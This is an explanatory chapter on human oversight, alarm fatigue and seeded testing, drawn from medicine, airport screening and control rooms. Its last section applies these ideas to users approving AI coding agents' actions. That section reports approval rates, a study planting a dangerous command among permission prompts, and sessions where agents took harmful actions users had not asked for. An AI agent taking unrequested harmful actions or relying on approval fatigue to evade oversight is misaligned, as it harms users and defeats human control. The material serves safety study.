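The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the stricter wording or controls may explain only part of the gap. Still, about 51,600 reminders intercepted nothing. The hospital could probably remove most of them or list them for a pharmacist to review. Making them mandatory would raise the interception rate but could also delay needed treatment, as the block on warfarin orders did in Philadelphia.

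### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner described the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine often stopped because of minor faults and displayed the word "Malfunction" with a number that the operator's manual did not explain. After many of these stops, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". A therapist at one clinic reported that the machine stopped for dose-rate faults about 40 times on some days.

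On March 21, 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave a patient a massive overdose, then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The screen indicated that he had received much less than the prescribed dose. The operator was used to such stops and pressed P to proceed, and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. In April 1986, the same fault caused a fatal overdose in another patient at the clinic.

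The operator had learned from frequent messages to continue treatment, but she might have done so even if they had been rare, because the screen indicated an underdose. The first overdose had also happened before any message appeared. Earlier models had hardware that could prevent such an overdose, but the Therac-25 relied on software, which had a fault. The manufacturer should have disabled the P key after any stop that involved the dose, and required staff to check on the patient and measure the machine's output with a separate instrument before resuming treatment.

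## Keeping operators attentive through feedback and practice

Even with well-chosen alarms, people tend to do the operator's job badly. In the control room, 998 of every 1,000 actions are harmless, so an operator who checks them finds nothing wrong for almost the whole shift. Attention can fall during such a shift, people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, and they lose skill at tasks the automation has taken over.

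### Attention over a watch

In the Second World War, radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock for two hours and report whenever its hand jumped forward two positions instead of one. They also did worse after half an hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes.

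Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, recount this history and point out that almost all the later evidence comes from laboratories. They looked for the decline in real work, using the records of 360 experts who had read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. The experts found as large a share of cancers late in a session as early on, even after 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. By the 200th case, they recalled 3.24% of women for further tests, down from 4.66% at the start, and took 55 seconds per case, down from 74.

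A reader whose mind wanders can look at a mammogram again, because it stays on the screen until they have finished with it, whereas the jump of a clock hand is over in a moment. The experts also chose their own pace and breaks.

In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, radiologists' detections fell slightly over the first 100 cases, by 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while their false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. That is one fewer cancer found for every 50 false alarms avoided, which looks more like a rising threshold for flagging cases than simple inattention.

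Operators can miss a pressure spike that shows for only ten seconds, just as people missed the brief signals in Mackworth's clock test. A command awaiting approval stays available for inspection, as a mammogram does. The software should therefore keep the spike on the screen until somebody acknowledges it.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People also miss more targets of a particular kind when that kind is rare. In a screening game with 78 illegal items, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets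 that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the women in that workload had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven could be seen.

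The two readings differed in setting as well as in how rare cancer was. The second took place in a laboratory, where the radiologists knew that no patient depended on them. That should have made them less careful, if anything, but they missed fewer cancers.

The effect arises partly because people change their threshold. By the earlier formula for β, someone trying to minimize errors should require a likelihood ratio 99 times as high when 1% of cases are dangerous as when half are. That threshold is too high for a cancer service or a control room, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. People may also stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing.

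Making people search more thoroughly has proved difficult. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed attempts to remove the effect, including filming the searchers, making them wait before answering, and using an eye tracker to show them where they had not yet looked. The effect did disappear with one method, in which researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. But this method flags an item in every image, and the effect returned when people then had to decide whether that item was a target.

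### Skills that fade without use

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the work they are least prepared for. Operators keep their skill by running the plant, so even an experienced operator may lose it after years of watching a computer do the job. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators, who would never have run the plant by hand.

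Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps, and their results suggest that the decline can begin quickly. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between them may explain some of the fall.

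### Prompt feedback on each decision

With prompt feedback, operators learn whether they were right to approve or refuse a command. They can then correct a threshold that has drifted too high and see that their effort matters. For valve 14, the software could report within the hour whether the repair crew had been on the pipe.

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of feedback on 81 students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added displays that always contained a target. After answering each of these, some students saw a red circle around the target, and the others got no feedback. The students with feedback found 75.1% of targets in the ordinary displays, compared with 68.0% for the others. But the gap was not significantly smaller in the part without added displays, where nobody got feedback, so it may partly reflect a difference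 between the two groups.

Outside a laboratory, nobody may know the right answer for months. A radiologist who passes a mammogram as clear will hear about a missed cancer only if it later causes symptoms. An organisation that wants to give prompt feedback on rare dangers therefore usually has to plant simulated ones among the real cases, which also means that operators encounter them more often.

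### Threat images in airport X-ray scans

Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger explain that a screener who reports the threat sees a message revealing that the software had added it. If the screener doesn't react in time, a message reveals the miss. Another message appears when the screener reports a threat that the software did not add.

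At many European airports, screeners who catch too few projected threats must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

Several studies suggest that planted targets help people find real ones. In Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, newly trained US airport screeners searched several sets of images. Banned objects were rare in all but the fourth set. The screeners did better when the objects became common, and the improvement lasted into the final set, where the objects were rare again. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with those that had not. Screeners there found the work more engaging. Airports that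 adopt such a system may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

In Becker's experiment with 81 students, the planted targets raised the share of displays containing a target from 20% to 40%. Students then found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary displays, up from 68.7%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. But detection improved mostly for whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another of their experiments, detection of a letter that they never planted did not improve. Eye tracking showed that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted letter.

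Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried for the rare-target effect, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these also raised false alarms. False alarms may have stayed low in Becker's experiments because a T is easy to recognise once seen. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases in a simulated screening task did not improve detection over having two people screen.

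Projected threats can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and the screeners judged that about a third had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray but only 8% for images with a bag. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats, but some may have learned to look for flaws in the projection, which would not help them find a real bomb. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover test in the United States in which screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons.

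A control room could plant false commands in the same way. Planting ten a day would raise the share of harmful commands from 0.2% to about 1.2%. The planted commands should cover every kind of danger the staff fear, including faulty sensors, tampered settings and wrong valve numbers, because operators who see only planted valve errors will learn to check only valve numbers.

The software must stop a planted command before it reaches the plant, even if everyone approves it. Operators must also treat every harmful command as real until the software identifies it as a test. With ten planted commands and two real ones, 83% of the harmful commands an operator sees are tests, so the operator could easily assume that the next one is too.

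### Rotation and shorter watches

Under European rules quoted by CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research group, airport screeners should normally review X-ray images of cabin baggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least ten minutes. At a checkpoint, staff rotate between posts, so a screener might search bags by hand next. Rotation is harder when screeners work in a separate room with no other post to move to.

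There is little evidence for stopping at exactly 20 minutes. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* compared screeners who took ten-minute breaks during a simulated hour of baggage screening with screeners who worked straight through. Performance did not fall in either group, but the breaks reduced distress, which is a good reason to keep some of them. In a later trial with officers who screened real baggage remotely for up to an hour, CASRA (2023) concluded that 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if officers can stop early when their concentration fades.

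How long operators can work without a break depends on their workload. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an airport study in which screeners showed little decline over time at low or medium workloads but did decline when bags came quickly. A fixed time limit may therefore be too long during the holiday rush, even if it is shorter than necessary on a quiet morning.

Breaks also have drawbacks. The English mammogram readers recalled more women just after a break, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that the difference in recalls between the start and end of a long session would amount to 28,400 needless recalls a year in a programme that screens 2 million women. In a control room, the incoming operator also has to learn what the outgoing one was watching. A sensible policy would set a firm limit for watching live readings, perhaps 30 minutes, and let operators who work through a queue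 of commands decide when to stop, up to some maximum.

### Periods of manual work

During a period of manual work, the operator switches off part of the automation and does its job by hand. This exercises the skills that Bainbridge feared operators would lose and reminds them how the equipment behaves when it is working normally. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical.

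Manual work may also improve monitoring afterwards. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulator while automation handled the engine gauges. Everyone was poor at noticing when the automation failed. Participants who then took over the gauges for ten minutes noticed significantly more failures after handing them back than those who never took over. The experiment lasted only three half-hour sessions, so it can't show whether manual work preserves skill over years.

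The control room could have each operator run one pump by hand for ten minutes a shift, at a time when a mistake would do little harm. Operators should practise emergency shutdowns on a simulator rather than on a plant full of hot solvent. But Bainbridge noticed that engineers can program a simulator only with faults they have thought of, so training should include diagnosing faults from unfamiliar readings as well as rehearsing known emergencies.

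### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A machine's wrong answer can mislead people who would have been right on their own. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

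One remedy is an independent check between operator and machine, in which operators record their own judgement before the machine's answer appears. This requires them to examine the evidence, and a disagreement should prompt them to look again.

Earlier studies gave some support to this idea. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice on changing the ingredients of a meal. In one of them, people decided first and could then revise. Together, the three designs made people follow wrong advice less often than designs that simply showed the advice with an explanation, although people liked them less. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

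Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues found no benefit in a randomised study published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened first, recorded an answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

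The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then lowered its accuracy in steps, to 90% for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the next ten and zero for the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who judged before seeing the AI's answer got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of the physicians who judged first had not become significantly less accurate over the session, but they were changing correct answers to wrong ones. Only six of the 48 physicians reported noticing that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did when asked directly.

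Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians lost confidence in their own answers before they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure. The study was small, and a real fault might develop over months rather than over 40 cases. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a recorded first answer as sufficient protection.

A physician who disagreed with the AI could only replay the same recording, which gave no new reason to prefer either answer. In a clinic, an ultrasound scan might settle the disagreement. In the control room, an operator who disagrees with the software about valve 14 should have to call the crew leader before changing their answer.

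Recording the operator's first answer can also reveal a drop in the software's accuracy, even if the operator doesn't notice it. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, operators alone are right 75% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 30% of cases. If the software's accuracy drops to 50%, they will disagree in half. Over 40 cases, that is about 20 disagreements instead of 12, enough for a supervisor to investigate. The count is useful only if operators answer before they see the software's answer.

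### When feedback misleads

Feedback can make operators perform worse if it covers only some of their decisions. If the control room investigates only refusals, a single reviewer learns of about 20 needless refusals a day but never of a harmful action that went ahead, so every correction gives the reviewer a reason to approve more.

Staff also get no feedback on the cases they missed when they follow up only those that set off an alert. Evans and colleagues told radiologists about a planted mammogram only if they tried to report it as abnormal, so a radiologist who missed a planted cancer learned nothing from it. That suited an experiment on normal working conditions but would be a poor way to train anyone. Threat image projection avoids the problem because operators get a message after a miss as well as a hit.

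An organisation can learn about real misses only by following up cases that seemed safe. In the English mammogram study, screening found cancer in 8,761 women. The study used cancer registry records to find another 2,046 women whose cancer caused symptoms within three years of screening. The Norwegian study left out missed cancers, so it could not show what share of all cancers the radiologists caught.

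In the control room, reviewing a random sample of approved commands would be a slow way to find harmful ones. Only about one in 2,450 approved commands is harmful, so finding one would take about 200 hours at five minutes per command. The site would do better to review commands that scored just below the alert threshold and to trace every incident back to the person who approved the command.

Good outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose an operator stops looking up work permits before approving commands. If 0.2% of the commands are harmful, there is an 82% chance that the operator can skip 100 checks without approving a harmful one, and skipping them saves more than eight hours. A manager who looks only at accidents and speed will probably praise that operator. Feedback should therefore also cover whether the operator opened the permit and read the pressure, even when nothing went wrong.

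## Measuring whether the safeguards still work

Reviewers can find out whether operators have stopped checking without waiting for an accident. They can examine the control room's records, plant errors to see whether operators catch them, and measure how much two operators' findings overlap. The results of all three methods are easy to misread.

### Warning signs in the records

A high approval rate can mean that an operator isn't checking, but a perfect operator would also have one when harmful actions are rare. In the control room, a perfect operator would approve 99.8% of actions, so one day without a refusal means little. Over a month, though, that operator would refuse about 60 actions, so one who refused none would clearly have a problem. Of the 20 actions a day that need two people, 2 are harmful, so a perfect operator would approve only 90% of them, and a rate near 100% is a warning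 within a few days.

Approval rates can also leave out much of what a reviewer does. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may wiretap or search suspected foreign agents, and press reports often put its approval rate above 99%. Its presiding judge told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such figures cover only final applications (Walton, 2013). Over three months that year, 24.4% of matters changed substantively after the court asked questions or took action. In 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the court denied none of 352 applications in full but denied 15 in part and modified the orders in 69 others. A useful log therefore records changes and withdrawals as well as refusals.

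The court relied on a check inside the FBI that turned out to be much weaker than it appeared. An agent had to file a supporting document for every factual statement in an application, a supervisor had to confirm that the file was complete, and both had to sign a form. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 approved applications and found problems with all of them. The Justice Department then reported 209 errors to the court, four of which it considered material. The signature was usually the only record of the supervisor's review, so the auditors could not tell whether supervisors had compared any statement with its source.

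The log should also show when each operator opened and approved a request. Suppose the fastest operator needs 40 seconds to look up a work permit and a pressure reading. If an operator approves a request after three seconds, they didn't look these up, unless they did so before opening it. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that the operator did check, because the request may just have sat open on the screen.

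Two operators who never disagree are another warning sign. Suppose they check the 20 actions on the short list independently, and each refuses 80% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. They should disagree about 40 times in 30 days. If they never do, one is probably copying the other, or they are talking through their doubts before either enters a decision. The reviewer should ask them which it is, since those conversations may have stopped some harmful actions.

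When operators close alerts without acting, the alerts may be at fault. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined six months of alerts at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals. Of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides, and staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time. One of them prompted physicians to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished the list. Another, about isolating infectious patients, began to appear far more often in April 2023 although nobody had changed it, around the time the hospitals ended universal masking for COVID-19.

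An override rate alone can't distinguish these causes from inattention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends also tracking response times, the reasons staff give and what happens to patients afterwards. The reviewer should visit the workplace too, because a log can list alarms that nobody heard. At a chemical works in ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, there were so many nuisance alarms that staff had left the horn disabled since the plant was commissioned.

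### Estimating true alerts and misses

A reviewer can estimate the positive predictive value from the log. At the middle of its three thresholds, the control room's software raises about 350 alerts in 30 days. If 50 of them are true, the positive predictive value is 14%. Allowing for chance, the long-run figure is probably between 11% and 18%.

Somebody has to establish whether each alert was true, for example by asking the crew leader whether anyone was on the pipe. If the reviewer counted an alert as true whenever the operator acted on it, the result would only measure how often operators follow the software's alerts. The reviewer should also report the alerts that nobody could confirm as true or false. If there are 30 of these in addition to the 50 true alerts, the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 14% to 23%.

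Misses are harder to count. At the middle threshold, only about 1 in 2,900 of the actions that raise no alert is harmful, so random sampling finds few misses, as it does with approved commands.

Sampling just below the threshold works much better. About 40 actions a day score between the lowest threshold and the middle one, and about 1 in 170 of these is harmful. This band contains about 70% of the misses. If the reviewer checks a random quarter of it for a month, about 300 actions, and finds two harmful ones, the estimate for the whole band is 2 × 4 = 8 harmful actions. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number could easily be half or twice that.

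Some dangers, such as a new kind of tampering, score far below the threshold because the software doesn't recognise them. Sampling near the threshold won't find these, so the reviewer also needs reports of incidents and near misses, and a small random sample of the remaining cases.

### How many seeded tests are enough

Seeded tests measure misses directly because the reviewer knows which commands are harmful. A joint miss occurs when both operators approve a planted harmful command. The control room may already use these tests for training.

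If n tests produce no joint misses, the 95% upper limit on the true joint miss rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The approximation works for more than about 30 tests. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

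| Tests with no joint miss | 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the joint miss rate is under 1% takes about 300 tests with no joint misses, or about 475 if there is one. Small test programmes detect only serious problems. For example, a pair that jointly misses 10% of errors still has a 12% chance of having no joint misses in 20 tests.

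The control room could run 300 tests in a month by planting ten commands a day. Other workplaces need far longer to run that many. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center tested its alcohol analysts with 317 blood samples disguised as real cases between September 2015 and July 2018. Analysts who know about a test may take more care than usual, so declared tests may not show how they handle real cases.

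For the same reason, reviewers shouldn't announce which files they will audit. FBI policy recommended that supervisors recheck a file before a scheduled accuracy review. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the department lawyers who conduct some of these reviews no longer plan to tell the FBI in advance which applications they will examine.

The control room has to test the two operators together, because separate tests don't measure how often both miss the same error. If each misses 10% of errors, the joint rate could range from 1%, if their misses are independent, to 10%, if they miss the same errors. The upper limit on the miss rate also applies only to errors like the planted ones. If the 300 tests are split equally among ten kinds of danger, the upper limit for any one kind is about 10%, because it is based on only 30 tests.

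The 3/n rule also explains why finding no harmful actions in a random sample of unflagged ones is poor evidence. With a sample of 300, the upper limit on the harmful share is 1%, or about 300 harmful actions a month. In this example the true number is about 10.

### Estimating what both operators missed

In capture-recapture, biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a later catch. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) explain in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* how software engineers use this method to estimate how many defects inspectors have missed.

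Suppose operators A and B independently check the same commands for 25 days. A finds 40 errors, B finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. B found 28 of A's 40, or 70%. If B also found 70% of all the errors, the total is 35/0.7, which is the same as

40 × 35 / 28 = 50.

Together they found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 errors, so about three got past both. Chapman's version of the formula is more reliable for small numbers. It adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which here gives an estimated total of 49.9 errors.

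*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the reviewer needs to know which errors only A found, which only B found and which both found. In many workplaces, B never sees a command that A has refused, so during the measurement the software has to send every command to both operators and store their answers separately.

The formula assumes that the operators err independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, they also tend to find the same ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 errors and each operator finds 80, but B misses 12 of the 20 that A missed. B then finds 8 errors that A missed and 72 that A also found, so the estimate is 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. Since the operators have found 88 errors between them, the reviewer would conclude that about one remains, when there are 12.

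The formula can become useless if B is primed by seeing A's findings first. Suppose A shows B the list of 40 errors, and B agrees with all of them and adds the same 7 as before. The estimate is 40 × 47 / 40 = 47, the number they found, so no errors seem to remain. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) describe the same problem in public health, where one agency refers people to another and researchers then compare the two agencies' lists. Their paper, *Recapture or Precapture?*, calls the referred people "precaptured".

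Researchers often find this kind of dependence in public health data, according to *On the estimation of population size* (2017). Two lists alone can't reveal it, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three. A third person could check the same commands for a few days. The control room could also apply the formula to planted errors alone. If it estimates 20 when 25 were planted, the estimate for real errors is probably too low as well.

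False finds instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to the "ghost" animals that mistakes in genetic tests add to wildlife counts. If 5 of B's 35 finds were not errors and A had not listed them, the estimate should have been 40 × 30 / 28, or about 43, instead of 50. Someone should confirm each error before it enters the calculation.

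Studies disagree about whether the method is accurate enough with two people. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 kinds of two-person inspection, 1,000 times each, and found that Chapman's version led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which used data from real inspections, found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and that the estimates were substantially too low.

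Both findings can be right, because an estimate can be too low and still lead to the right decision. In an example from El-Emam and Laitenberger, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the formula estimates a total of 24. They seem to have found 83% of the defects when they found 67%, but both figures are above the 57% that software inspections find on average, so comparing either one with that average leads to the same decision. With only two operators, a high estimate of remaining errors is a good reason to check again, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few errors remain.

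### Who may change a threshold

Two people should approve any change to a threshold, and at least one of them should not be an operator who would get fewer alerts as a result. The request should include the evidence for the change, the kinds of alert it would remove, and the results that would lead the site to reverse it.

The safest trial is a silent one, in which the software applies the new threshold in the background while operators continue to receive alerts at the old one. Suppose the control room is considering its highest threshold, which would cut alerts from about 12 a day to 2. Over two weeks, the new threshold would have removed about 130 alerts, about seven of them for harmful commands. Staff can then decide, without having put anyone in danger, whether saving 11 hours of checking justifies leaving seven harmful commands unflagged.

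If the change still seems worthwhile, the site can try it on one shift. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) advises hospitals to make one or a few changes at a time, keep the old version so they can restore it, and confirm on the day of release that the change is live. In the control room, any operator should be able to restore the old threshold without a second person's confirmation if the old threshold was more cautious. The approval should also set a review date. At the Mayo Clinic, people who propose a new alert report on its value within three months.

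Software could also adjust its own threshold by treating every approved command as safe, but operators may approve commands without paying attention. Suppose 100 alerts about a disabled pressure sensor include 5 real dangers, and tired operators approve all 100 commands. The software would classify such commands as harmless and stop flagging them. Without alerts, operators would have no reason to check these commands, so there would be no refusals to correct the mistake.

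A high approval rate is a reason to investigate an alert, but the decision to remove it should rest on other evidence. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, for example, looks for false alerts in records of drugs that patients have tolerated rather than in doctors' past overrides. The control room could likewise use crew leaders' reports and later instrument readings.

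### Removing useless alerts at a hospital and a refinery

Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a programme called Clickbusters in 2020 to improve the alerts in its patient records. The hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted them only 1.5% of the time. In two rounds of about three months each, 24 volunteers, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, reviewed 84 alerts. They checked how each alert worked, how often staff accepted it and what the medical evidence supported, and they consulted the people who received it most. The hospital turned off 10 of the alerts, changed 42 and left 32 as they were.

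McCoy and colleagues calculated that this removed 71,227 alerts a week, or about 15%, after adjusting for changes in how often other alerts appeared. A single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of them. The volunteer who dealt with it was a primary care doctor with no certificate in building alerts. Reviewing the most frequent alerts first is therefore likely to save more time than reviewing them all in equal depth.

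The organisers gave prizes, including one for removing the most clicks, which could tempt people to remove useful alerts. They also awarded points for analysing and evaluating each alert. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), the programme's sponsors or clinical committees decided on the recommended changes. The article also describes all 71,227 alerts as interruptive, which can't be right, because only 42,982 interruptive alerts appeared each week before the programme began.

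McCoy and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure harm to patients. Their results don't show whether any of the removed alerts would have prevented an injury, or whether doctors paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

The problem was much worse at the Mina Abdullah refinery in Kuwait, where the five operators of one part of the plant each received over 450 alarms an hour after an expansion added 200,000 alarm points. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, who work for the refinery's owner, found that contractors had documented the alarms in different formats and that some settings in the control system didn't match the design. Engineers built a single database of every alarm and used software to find the mismatches. A team from operations, maintenance, engineering and process safety then reviewed the alarms, attached its reports to formal change requests and recorded its comments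 in the database.

Alarms fell more than 30-fold, but Al-Mutairi and colleagues compared the same equipment before and after the review, so some of the fall may have happened anyway as the new units settled down. Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* reports a smaller improvement at Irving Oil, where a review cut configured alarms by 35% and the average daily alarm rate by 45%.

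Even after a 30-fold reduction, each Kuwaiti operator would get about 15 alarms an hour, or 2.5 every ten minutes. That rate is poor by the standards in the industry guides, so the refinery may have needed to cut alarms further.

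## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and operating other programs. If someone asks an agent to tidy a folder, the agent decides which files to delete. A wrong command can destroy a database or publish a company's secrets, so many agents ask the user to approve risky actions before taking them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such approval requests in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

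The agent proposes an action and the user confirms it, so the user is the only human check. The user usually set the task and wants it finished, and refusing a command may mean more work. A programmer may also see dozens or hundreds of confirmation prompts a day.

### How often people approve

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts. An earlier count, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for tasks.

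As with the control room's operators, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users do reject some plans, but they may do so because they dislike the design rather than because the plan is dangerous. Their settings are better evidence that many have stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that turns off approval prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

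Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with approving many requests, and some users notice it in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so users are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

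### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

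Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated filter, a program that allows or blocks each action. The remaining figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the filter stopped 89% and did equally well throughout the session. Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

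The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose and less reason to know which commands were out of place. A developer protecting a company's customer records would probably stop more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands, though how many more is unknown. Dangerous commands were rare in the study, and rarity makes people miss more of them in real work too.

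Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A language model graded the harm, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the filter, which lets its agents work longer without stopping.

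### What a person adds to the filter

If the filter and the tester had both checked every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The filter alone stopped 89.0%, so having a person also check every prompt would have caught about six more of every 1,000 dangerous commands.

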